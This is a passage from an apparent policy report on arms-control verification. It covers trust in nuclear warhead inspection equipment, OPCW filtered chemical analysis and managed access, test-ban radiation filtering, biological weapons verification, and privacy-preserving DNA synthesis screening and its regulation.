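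This test was fairly easy because the false item had an extra isotope with its own peak. Kütt and Glaser also chose the threshold arbitrarily. Glaser and colleagues later used a threshold of 30. Even if all warheads of a type were identical, a genuine item would exceed that threshold by chance about once in 1,000 tests, which is a thousand times the false-alarm rate that Fetter and Cochran wanted.

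The experiment showed that a 1 MHz processor can do the calculation, but not that two suspicious governments would trust it. The 6502 is still in production, so an inspector would need evidence that a chip was old or that its circuit matched the known design. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate both, using high-resolution X-ray microscopy to check the circuit. The two cards are new, so their age is not a reason to trust them. One also contains a commercial power-supply module, though Kütt and Glaser say separate components could easily replace it. They did not report a trial in which one team tried to hide a function in the machine and another tried to find it.

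Simple machines can leak information too. IBX II stops after a fixed number of counts, so the length of the measurement reveals how strongly the item radiates, a problem Sastre pointed out in 1988. Glaser and colleagues suggest having the machine wait until an agreed time to show the result.

Bubble detectors avoid more of these problems than old chips do. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston note that anyone can check a bubble detector at any time by exposing it to a calibrated neutron source. If the host has followed the rules, the detectors contain no secrets after the measurement, so the inspector can examine them. The neutron generator still needs electronics, but it records nothing about the warhead, and the inspector could study it as much as they liked. The drawback is the risk of accidental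 exposure that Sandia's reviewers identified.

### Lessons from the exercises

The joint exercises tested procedures much more thoroughly than they tested trust in equipment. In the 2009 exercise, the host supplied everything the inspectors used inside the dismantlement area, and its staff took all the measurements and applied all the seals while the inspectors watched. The players assumed that both sides had already certified and authenticated the equipment. Nobody authenticated it in practice, although Britain and Norway studied some of the issues separately in their work on the information barrier.

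The inspectors could use their own instruments only in an office outside the high-security area. To check for hidden nuclear material, they swept the dismantlement area with the host's gamma-ray and neutron monitors before and after the work. They also checked the people, equipment and containers that went in and out, except for sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its parts. The sweeps took a lot of time. Dismantling one mock bomb took several days, and the fictional treaty covered ten bombs.

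The next exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. Britain hosted it at a real site belonging to its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norway sent the inspectors. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help. The hosts would not provide plans of the building, and they described it so ambiguously that the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. Safety rules on fire and explosives also restricted the inspectors more than they had expected.

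The hosts would not discuss how the containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge how well the seals or the radiation detector would work on them. The inspectors also knew too little about the room where the detector would operate to rule out interference by the hosts. They left without a suitable plan for inspections and with an incomplete picture of what happened at the site. Even a machine that works perfectly can therefore fail to convince inspectors if they cannot trust its surroundings.

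Britain and Norway concluded that the parties should agree on procedures in advance, including definitions of terms, and that inspectors would probably need several visits before the procedures were ready. Changing how a nuclear site works could take a long time because domestic regulators would have to agree. The parties would also have to protect the equipment from its arrival to its removal. The UK-Norway Initiative described authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping track of it, as "elaborate and time-consuming".

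It also distinguished trust from confidence. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts may start to trust them and mistake that trust for confidence in the evidence. Two governments that distrust each other could still both have confidence in a good procedure. Britain and Norway worked with King's College London to study this in six exercises with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, which presents some of the findings, warns that complete confidence is probably "impossible or at best very challenging".

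After a 2011 workshop with twelve countries that have no nuclear weapons, the UK-Norway Initiative reported that delegates found its scenario realistic but thought real hosts might be more hostile. The delegates also discussed how much confidence would be enough, a question the organisers said needed much more work.

Larger groups took up the subject in 2015, when Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed a partnership called the Quad. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which more than 25 countries joined, began the same year. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, explain that the International Partnership divided disarmament into 14 steps, from removing a weapon from its missile to disposing of its parts. For some of the dismantlement steps, its experts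 reviewed the available technologies and looked for gaps. This work shows where inspectors would need equipment, but each device still has to satisfy both sides. Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, listed trust in equipment among the key remaining challenges.

### Can anyone prove that a machine is clean?

Yan and Glaser call the possibility of hidden trapdoors and leaks a "serious" obstacle to adopting information barriers. Kütt and Glaser write that after almost thirty years "no viable and widely accepted system has emerged", and Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had successfully authenticated one. These published reviews describe what engineers have achieved so far, without ruling out future success, and do not quite say that no accepted method can prove an electronic system free of hidden functions.

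The INMM paper comes closest to the stronger claim, warning that it may be difficult or perhaps impossible to convince "truly skeptical" hosts and inspectors. But it also cites the British and Norwegian work as evidence that strong barriers are feasible. The four works should not count as independent opinions, because Glaser is an author of all of them and Glaser's group was developing alternatives to conventional barriers. But people who built conventional barriers broadly agree with them about the state of the field. At the 2011 workshop, it was widely accepted that machines both sides could trust would still require major technological development.

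For modern processors, the stronger claim seems about right. An inspector cannot check billions of transistors against a design that the manufacturer keeps secret, and random selection does not help if the examination misses the alteration. The argument for minimal devices is that simpler machines are much easier to check. With a few thousand transistors and a published circuit, an inspector could in principle compare the whole chip with its design. Proving the entire machine clean would also require checking the detector, the cards, the program and the room, and being sure that nobody had touched them since.

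A treaty may not need proof. Britain and Norway came to see verification as a combination of many elements, each of which might be weak by itself. A hidden function would then be less useful to a cheating host, because the device's light would also have to be consistent with the seals, the records and everything else the inspectors knew about the item. But the other evidence does not help the host with certification, since a single leak could reveal the item's design.

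The parties also haven't agreed on how good a machine has to be. Bonin and colleagues complain that the field has no standard measure of performance, like miles per gallon for cars, so nobody can say which of two barriers is better or how much leakage would be acceptable. The measure that Reinhardt and colleagues proposed in a companion paper could fill part of this gap, but it quantifies what the inspector learns from the light, assuming the machine works as designed.

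## Laboratories and chemical plants: managed access and filtered analysis

Chemical weapons inspectors have taken filtered instruments into working factories since 2006, so there is a record of how filtered analysis works in ordinary use. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets countries make dangerous chemicals for peaceful purposes.

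The Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Governments declare the plants that handle these chemicals, along with thousands of others that might be able to make them. In 2024, 5,072 facilities in 80 countries were open to inspection, and the OPCW inspected 200 of them (OPCW, 2025).

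An inspector at a Schedule 2 plant has to check that there are no undeclared scheduled chemicals there. Unlike a warhead inspector, who wants to know whether an object is genuine, the plant inspector is looking for something a cheating host would want to hide. The company worries that a sample taken for this check could also reveal how it makes its products.

### Showing only the matches

*Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Gregg, 2014) describes the method. The plant's own staff take the sample, which might be a finished product, waste or a wipe from inside a pipe. The inspectors inject a tiny amount into a gas chromatograph, which separates the mixture so that its chemicals come out one after another. A mass spectrometer then breaks up the molecules of each chemical and records the masses of the pieces, producing a spectrum that can be used to identify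 the chemical.

A full set of spectra could show a competitor much of the recipe. The OPCW therefore uses software called AMDIS, which an American government institute developed for it. AMDIS compares each spectrum with the OPCW's reference library. In restricted, or "blinded", mode, it shows inspectors only the chemicals that match. In open mode, they can also use other tools, including commercial libraries of ordinary chemicals if the host accepts them.

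The display names chemicals instead of showing a pass or a fail, and its library has grown to more than 4,700 chemicals, so in principle the display could reveal a good deal. At a compliant plant, though, it should mostly name chemicals the company has already declared.

Trust is easier to establish in chemical inspections than in warhead inspections. The inspectors bring their own instrument, so they don't have to authenticate a machine that the host built, and the host mainly needs to know that no secrets will leave with it. OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008) describes 11 one-day visits by governments to the OPCW's laboratory to see the equipment. Some governments disliked having the commercial libraries on the instrument's hard disk, so the OPCW removed them, and inspectors can now install them only when the host agrees.

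The filter limits the choice of equipment. In 2014 the OPCW's hand-held infrared and Raman detectors and its smaller mobile mass spectrometer had no restricted mode. If a host insisted on the filter, inspectors therefore had to use the bulky instrument, which took a long time to set up.

### Why most hosts chose open mode

The OPCW first tried sampling at 13 plants in 13 countries between September 2006 and March 2008. It used restricted mode at only two. The OPCW reported that most governments were satisfied that open mode would not compromise business secrets and accepted that the extra tools would help clear up ambiguous results.

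The second reason matters for filter design. A filtered instrument can produce a match that looks incriminating while hiding the data that would explain it from inspectors, so an innocent host then has a good reason to turn the filter off. None of the 13 inspections found an undeclared scheduled chemical.

The OPCW's later reports give totals for sampling but not how often hosts asked for restricted mode. Its *Progress Report on the Use of Sampling and Analysis* (2016) counts 82 sampling inspections at Schedule 2 plants by February 2016. The annual number then fell from 11 in 2016 to none in 2021 and 2022, before rising to six in 2024. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections of all kinds, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), and about one in forty involved sampling.

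Cost is part of the explanation. In 2008 a sampling inspection needed two extra chemists and about €15,000 more than an ordinary one, and the team usually took only one to three samples. The whole programme has also shrunk, from 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic to 200 in 2024. In March 2026 the UK government was still asking for a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

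### False matches and missing chemicals

Inspectors routinely get matches with scheduled chemicals that the plant has not declared. The 2016 progress report attributes them to two causes. Some are false positives, in which an unscheduled chemical has a similar structure to a scheduled one and produces a similar spectrum. Others are correct matches, but the chemical is an impurity in an amount too small to require declaration. The OPCW's scientific advisers concluded that even some Schedule 1 chemicals could form as impurities during ordinary production.

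The report gives no rate for either kind of match. According to the report, inspectors resolved the false positives by analyzing the rest of the data in detail, which is easier when they can see all of it. In 2008 the procedure also identified chemicals without measuring their amounts, although a rough amount would have helped to confirm that a chemical was only an impurity. A filter that released slightly more information would have protected innocent companies better.

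The filter also misses any chemical that is not in its library. At one of the first 13 plants, the library lacked data on three of the four declared chemicals. The inspectors knew about those three because the company had declared them, but in restricted mode a concealed chemical missing from the library would not have appeared on the screen. Gregg notes that gas chromatography-mass spectrometry itself cannot analyse the scheduled toxins ricin and saxitoxin, so inspectors carry disposable kits that work rather like pregnancy tests.

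If a result remains unclear, there is an agreed next step. Under the procedure in an OPCW fact sheet, each sample is divided into eight portions. The host keeps one, the inspectors use two on site, and the other five are available for outside laboratories. At least two of these laboratories must test the sample independently. The host can use its own portion to challenge a result, an option that designers of warhead tests have mostly not provided. According to the fact sheet, restricted mode may stop chemists from fully identifying what a sample contains. When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, it does not limit the analysis to scheduled chemicals.

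### Managed access, step by step

The instrument is only one of the ways in which a host can protect secrets. Managed access means inspection under agreed limits on where inspectors go and what they see, measure and take away. The most detailed rules are for challenge inspections, which any member of the Convention can request at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. Under the verification annex in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an inspection would go roughly like this:

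1. The accusing government names a site. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border.
2. The two sides settle the boundary of the site while the inspectors monitor vehicles leaving it. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
3. The team proposes a plan and negotiates access to particular places. Host staff escort the inspectors along the agreed routes.
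4. Before the inspectors enter a sensitive area, the host may remove papers, log off computers and put covers, called shrouds, over equipment and displays.
5. Where a site has many sensitive buildings, the host may offer random selective access. The inspectors choose an agreed number or percentage of the buildings and enter only those.
6. The two sides negotiate sampling. The host may restrict the analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products.
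7. If the host has covered or closed something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has nothing to do with the accusation. For example, it could lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

Random selective access works like choosing copies of a circuit at random. If one of 20 similar buildings held something forbidden, inspectors who chose five would have a one in four chance of entering it. The host does not know which five they will choose, so it would have to clean up all 20 to be safe.

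Managed access differs from a simple right to keep secrets because the host decides what to cover but then has to satisfy the inspectors by some other means. Both sides can improvise at a site that nobody planned for, which a machine with fixed thresholds cannot do. But managed access also depends heavily on the judgment of the people present, and the British and Norwegian exercises showed how easily cautious hosts can leave inspectors with too little evidence.

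No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so these rules have been tested in exercises but never in a real dispute. A lack of suspicion cannot explain the absence of requests. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, but the OPCW could never verify that the declaration was complete, and it documented many chemical attacks afterwards.

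Routine inspections have a narrower scope. OPCW's *Refinements in the Conduct of Inspections* (2013) reports that inspectors would not go beyond their mandate even when a host offered to show them irrelevant buildings. The Convention also has no provision for a host to tell inspectors about anything outside the declared site, such as an undeclared plant next door. This keeps the monitoring within its agreed limits, but it also means that inspectors ignore some useful evidence.

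The same review reports that in 323 of the 417 industry inspections in 2010 and 2011, or 77 per cent, something on site differed from the declaration. At general chemical plants, the differences included the number of production units, the product codes and the name or address of the site. Only 25 of the 417 inspections raised an issue that needed further attention. An automatic monitor that treated every discrepancy as a violation would have reported violations in all 323 inspections.

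The review also explains why a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. A single positive result can show that a Schedule 1 chemical is present, but inspectors would have to verify everything that goes on at the site to confirm that there is none.

### Radiation measurements under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans the underground explosions that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree to inspect. It has not entered into force, so its inspectors have only held exercises. In a real inspection, they would search for radioactive isotopes left by an explosion, taking samples and using detectors in the air and on the ground. The detectors could also pick up signs of other nuclear work in the area. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* therefore lets the host shroud equipment and limit measurements to the types and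 energies of radiation relevant to the inspection.

Engineers then have to decide where to put the filter. In the 1990s, Kreek, Buckley and Wild compared two options in *Initial Recommendations for Restricting Gamma-Ray Spectrometry Measurements of Radionuclides for On-Site Inspections*. The machine could record the whole gamma-ray spectrum but display results only for the relevant isotopes, or record only the narrow energy bands where those isotopes have peaks.

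Kreek and colleagues expected that recording less would cause mistakes, even though it looks safer for the host. Near 80,000 electronvolts, for instance, the machine could confuse xenon-133 and cerium-144, which inspectors are looking for, with iodine-131 and barium-133, which have industrial uses. Peaks at other energies would distinguish them, but the machine would not have recorded those. High background radiation could also obscure the signal in the chosen bands. The team concluded that a system that analysed everything but reported little would be more reliable and easier to build. Livermore, the American weapons laboratory where they worked, had already made customs officers a similar instrument that displayed and saved the results but not the spectrum.

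The drawback is that the machine then holds the data the host wants to protect, as a warhead information barrier does. Kreek and colleagues proposed similar precautions, including software on a read-only disc and no permanent storage of measurements.

A list of the isotopes present would not be enough either, because nuclear reactors release almost all of the isotopes that a nuclear explosion does. Inspectors need the ratios between isotopes to tell the two apart, so the filter has to let those ratios through. *Evaluation of gamma-spectrometry equipment for on-site inspection* lists 17 relevant isotopes that occur as particles. *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI* (Warren and Milbrath, 2017) describes how two American laboratories prepared spectra for compliant and non-compliant scenarios to test a third laboratory's filter. Independent tests of this kind would be useful for any filtered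 instrument.

### Biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. Several governments held trial inspections in the 1990s. Britain concluded from its trials at pharmaceutical sites that managed access could protect commercial secrets, but the American drug industry still opposed routine visits.

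The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. It argued that the protocol would do little to expose violators and would put national security and business secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the American government thought the inspections were too weak to detect cheating and already too revealing to accept.

In December 2022 the members set up a new working group to address subjects including compliance and verification. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in CBW Magazine (2025), thought governments were unlikely to strengthen the convention in the near term. They argued that any future opportunity to do so would require declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention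 with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

Declarations and visits would transfer to biology more easily than the filtered instrument. The chemical filter works because governments have agreed on a list of molecules, some of which have almost no peaceful use. But laboratories keep dangerous microbes to develop vaccines, tests and treatments, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows this. A match would show that an organism was present, but not what anyone intended to do with it. Quantity is also a weaker clue than it is for chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample.

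Equipment is just as ambiguous. Iraq told United Nations inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors first visited in 1991, but Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents there. Trade records provided important evidence by showing that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for microbes than its hospitals could have used. Inspectors had to combine records, interviews and visits because no single measurement would have settled the matter.

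The OPCW has faced a version of this problem under its own treaty. In 2013 its members disagreed about whether plants that use biological processes to make organic chemicals had to declare them, and they were still discussing such processes in 2024.

### Automated laboratories

In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments. The OPCW prioritizes sampling at plants whose equipment can easily switch between products, and by that standard an automated laboratory would deserve close attention. Such a laboratory would also have unusually detailed records, since the machines need explicit instructions for every step.

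The OPCW wrote in its 2008 report that chemical inspectors could not establish with certainty what was inside a vessel by checking records alone. A laboratory log has the same weakness, because it can show what a machine did to a tube but not whether the customer had labelled the tube correctly. An inspector would still need some physical samples and a way to compare them with the log.

Managed access would suit both ordinary and automated laboratories, because it does not depend on a complete list of forbidden things. But it is slow and needs skilled people, so it could work for occasional visits but not for checking every experiment. Continuous filtering needs something specific to look for. Biology's nearest equivalent to the chemical schedules is a list of dangerous genetic sequences, which some companies already use to check orders for DNA.

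## DNA synthesis: screening orders without reading them

Biologists often order DNA online. They send a company the sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard. A design from a textbook, a laboratory or an AI model is only information until someone turns it into a molecule that a living system can copy.

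*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. Several large suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily check the sequences and the customers.

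### Two secrets

In a warhead inspection the host has the secrets and both sides know the test. With DNA, the test may be secret too.

According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a customer's sequence design can be valuable intellectual property, and suppliers generally promise in their contracts to keep it secret. Some suppliers consider this promise critical to their business and are reluctant to let outsiders do the screening.

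The other secret is the list of dangerous sequences. Much of it is not sensitive, because the genomes of well-known pathogens are already public. But if a scientist discovers a new threat, adding it to a public list would tell everyone that it is dangerous. The MIT Media Lab, which employs some of the researchers behind an alternative, argues that a public list cannot block new threats without giving "rogue actors" blueprints and a reason to use them.

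### How SecureDNA compares two things that nobody may see

SecureDNA is a free screening system that tries to protect both secrets. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain its design in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* by first describing simpler designs that fail.

The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, called windows. The list contains windows of the same lengths from known hazards. If any window exactly matches one on the list, the order may be dangerous. The simplest way to check is to send all the windows to whoever holds the list, but that reveals the customer's design.

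The supplier could send a hash of each window instead. Unlike radiation measurements of a warhead, DNA sequences are text, so the same window always gives the same hash. But windows are short. Each position has four possible letters, so there are 4ᴸ possible windows of L letters, or about a million when L is 10. Real windows are longer, but a computer could still hash a great many guesses and see which hashes matched. The holder of the list could use this method to work out the order, and the supplier could use it to work out the list.

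Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from guessing the sequences. But the supplier and the holder of the list would both need the key to produce matching codes, and either could then use it to guess the other's sequences.

SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, the keyserver, which helps to compute each code without seeing the window. The supplier's software disguises the window with a random number β, the keyserver applies its key k, and the software removes the disguise. In the standard form of this technique, the window becomes a mathematical object M, and the steps are

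M → Mᵝ → (Mᵝ)ᵏ → Mᵏ

The keyserver receives only Mᵝ, which looks random because β is random. The supplier obtains Mᵏ without learning k and sends it to a database server, which holds the list in the same coded form and checks for an identical code.

The keyserver also limits how many codes it will compute, based on the fastest rate at which anyone could plausibly make DNA. This stops a supplier from testing billions of guesses. Warhead inspections need a similar limit on the number of tests.

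If a single keyserver held the whole key, anyone who stole it could decode both the orders and the list. Baum and colleagues therefore split the key into shares held by separate servers. In their example, any three of five servers can compute a code together, but two learn nothing about the key. Screening continues if two servers are offline. The servers also replace their shares regularly, for instance every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between changes.

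### What each party learns

The supplier has to know the sequence in order to make it, so the system hides the order only from the server operators.

| Party | If nothing matches | If something matches |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The order has passed | The order needs attention or permission; for a public hazard, which parts matched |
| Supplier | The order has passed, with a signed receipt | The verdict, the matching parts of a public hazard and any export restrictions |
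| Keyservers | Nothing about the sequence | Nothing about the sequence |
| Database server | The order's length, and possibly whether it shares parts with other orders | Which coded entries matched |

The receipt records the time, the number of windows and the version of the list. If someone later misused a supplier's products, the supplier could use the receipt to show that it had followed good practice. An information barrier's green light gives the inspector no comparable record of which test the barrier ran.

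Baum and colleagues designed the system so that nobody needs to hold a readable copy of the whole list. A scientist could add a new threat without revealing it to the server operators or, optionally, to other contributors, although someone still has to control who may add entries. The version they tested contained only public hazards, so it showed that the coded comparison works but not how people would run a secret list. If an order matched a secret entry, the customer would get a refusal without the explanation that the system gives for matches with public entries.

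The privacy guarantee depends on keyserver operators not colluding, because enough of them acting together could recover the key. A dishonest database operator could publish the coded list but could not read it without the keyservers. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), an outside study, found a structural weakness in how the parts of the version it examined identified one another, though it did not break the cryptography. Outsiders could find this weakness because SecureDNA publishes most of its code. A host usually cannot disclose as much about a machine that has measured a warhead.

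### Speed, false alarms and coverage

Baum and colleagues report that screening a typical order by coded comparison takes less time than loading most web pages. Their prototype could check 10 billion letters of DNA a year on servers costing about $8,000 annually. They estimate that $50,000 of server hardware could screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years. Checking whether two codes are identical is far easier than running the encrypted neural network that Turturica and Iancu tried on simulated warhead data.

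To measure false alarms, they screened more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. Over 99 per cent passed. The system would have refused about 0.4 per cent and flagged but allowed a similar share. Six million of the 67 million DNA letters screened came from DNA that stores computer data. This DNA is a good test of chance matches because it has no biological purpose, and none of it triggered an alarm.

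Baum and colleagues describe this as zero random false alarms, because every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. That description doesn't take into account who ordered the genes. The suppliers had made them for research, so most of the refusals would presumably have affected legitimate laboratories. Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive an initial refusal.

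They give these customers exemptions. A laboratory that develops poultry vaccines, for example, may need DNA from dangerous strains of bird flu. Its biosafety officer can approve the work in advance and issue a digital certificate, which the researcher submits with the order and confirms with a security key costing $20 to $30. The system then ignores the permitted hazards for that researcher and notifies the laboratory's head, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers. People who work with dangerous material therefore have the least privacy, but the notices go to institutions that already know about the work.

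The list covers pathogens and toxins under American, European and Chinese export controls, as well as all known viruses that can make people ill. In a control test, the researchers checked that the system detected sequences from every species on several official lists. The list only helps if companies screen orders against it. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that consortium members monitor 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. Yet only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. Both figures can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA, but a violator needs only one supplier that does not screen. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that no software can stop a supplier from opting out, so DNA screening also has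 the problem of undeclared activity.

### What a human reader adds

Most suppliers that screen use software that reads the order openly. One example is the Common Mechanism, a free program from IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. It first checks whether the order resembles known harmful sequences, then finds the organism whose DNA is most similar. If that organism is a regulated microbe other than a virus, the program checks whether the gene has a known harmless function and can be cleared. The supplier's staff review whatever it flags.

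A supplier that reads orders openly runs the screening program on its own computers, so no third party sees the sequence. Since the supplier must know the sequence anyway, SecureDNA's encryption gives an ordinary supplier's customers fairly little extra privacy. It helps more when an outside service does the screening or when the screening list must be secret.

The Common Mechanism's list is public, and at first it included only harmful sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. Wheeler and colleagues accept that this covers just a fraction of the sequences someone could misuse, but companies in any country can see exactly what the program looks for and confirm that it doesn't send their data to anyone. Wheeler and colleagues think more suppliers will adopt a tool they can inspect, and that this wider use outweighs the risk that someone will study the tool to avoid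 detection. For newer threats, they suggest sharing lists only with approved users. This would protect the information less strictly than SecureDNA does, but reviewers could still see why an order matched.

IBBIS reported a false-positive rate below 2 per cent in tests before it released the program in May 2024. IBBIS and SecureDNA each ran their own test, so this early figure is not evidence that SecureDNA is more accurate. The American government's standards institute is due to test screening programs itself, which should make comparisons easier.

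Two customers can order the same viral gene, one to make a vaccine and one to cause harm, and comparing sequences cannot distinguish them. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes the consortium's protocol, under which members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. A reviewer may therefore ask what the customer is working on or call the customer's biosafety officer. SecureDNA's exemptions also depend on human judgment, but a biosafety officer makes the decision before the order arrives.

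The hosts of chemical inspections often chose to turn the filter off so that inspectors could explain a misleading match. A DNA supplier may need to read a flagged order for the same reason. But just over two decades after the poliovirus experiment, the price of synthetic DNA had fallen more than a thousandfold, so the cost of human review takes up a growing share of what each order earns. A sensible compromise would be to screen orders automatically and have people read only the flagged ones, provided that customers know this will happen.

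### The rules in late 2026

In 2024, Wheeler and colleagues reported that no country legally required suppliers to screen orders. The United States had begun to use research funding instead. Under a federal framework issued that year, institutions with government grants were to buy only from suppliers that screened, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026.

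NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that led early development of the Common Mechanism.) Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order above a minimum length with a program approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the programs and suppliers with mock attacks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

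The policy also requires approved screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. The customer's privacy therefore depends on the false-alarm rate as well as the encryption. SecureDNA's servers do not have the sequence, so investigators who wanted to see it would probably have to get it from the supplier.

The policy's main gap is work without federal funding, an estimated 25 per cent of human pathogen research in the United States. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's report, says that Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's developers, welcomed the policy but pointed out this limit. Drew Endy of Stanford University noted that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

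Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the private market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). American rules could also affect suppliers abroad, which would have to comply to sell to buyers in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that these buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the market.

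The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual worldwide revenue. The European Commission published the proposal in December 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers since October 2024.

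None of this yet guarantees that the screening works. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) list the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Joshua, Janika and Tessa also want published information to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal cannot easily tell which suppliers are weak. That uncertainty is reasonable, but makes it harder for the public to judge whether suppliers have met the targets.

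### Machines on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order, and some customers value the machines for that reason. Privacy-preserving screening is more useful here than at an ordinary supplier, because without it the machine would have to send the design to its manufacturer or an online service for screening. Wheeler and colleagues report that most manufacturers expected to screen designs this way.

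Baum and colleagues found that a $50 computer could run SecureDNA's software for a benchtop synthesizer. The software's decision would be final there, whereas at an ordinary supplier it is only advice. No company employee would be there to notice a mistaken refusal, so the researcher would need an exemption or another source. The Common Mechanism could also run inside a machine. A public list would be easier to use there than a secret one, which would have to be protected from an owner with physical possession of the device.

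That possession also puts the equipment under the control of the party being inspected, a problem that inspectors also have with warhead detectors. A machine can enforce screening only if its owner cannot bypass the check. The new American policy requires new benchtop synthesizers to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require it, and many unscreened machines could therefore stay in use for years.

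### Known hazards and new designs

An information barrier suits DNA screening best when the task is to check whether an order contains a sequence on a fixed list. Sequences are exact, so the system can compare encoded versions of the order and the list without reading either, and no expert has to interpret the result. The list has to allow for biological variation, rather than for noisy measurements as a warhead template does, so SecureDNA's database also includes predicted variants of some hazards.

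Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder. In a 2025 study in *Science*, cited in *CRC-Screen* (2026), Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software did not reliably detect some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Software updates greatly improved detection but did not make it complete. Wheeler and colleagues hope that better tools for predicting function will help, but note that there is no scientific or legal agreement on which sequences count as dangerous. Even with perfect predictions, someone would still have to decide where the limit lies, whether or not an information barrier hides that decision.

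SecureDNA's developers expect new protein designs to erode their system's protection gradually. They suggest that companies controlling protein-design tools log hazardous designs so that screeners can look for them. They also propose keeping the coded records of past orders and giving the old keys to several trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search for a hazard that nobody had listed when the customer ordered it. This might deter an attacker who feared being traced, but it would not stop the first attack. It would also mean storing codes for millions of harmless orders, along with a way to search them.

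## Computing: sealed records and closed evaluation rooms

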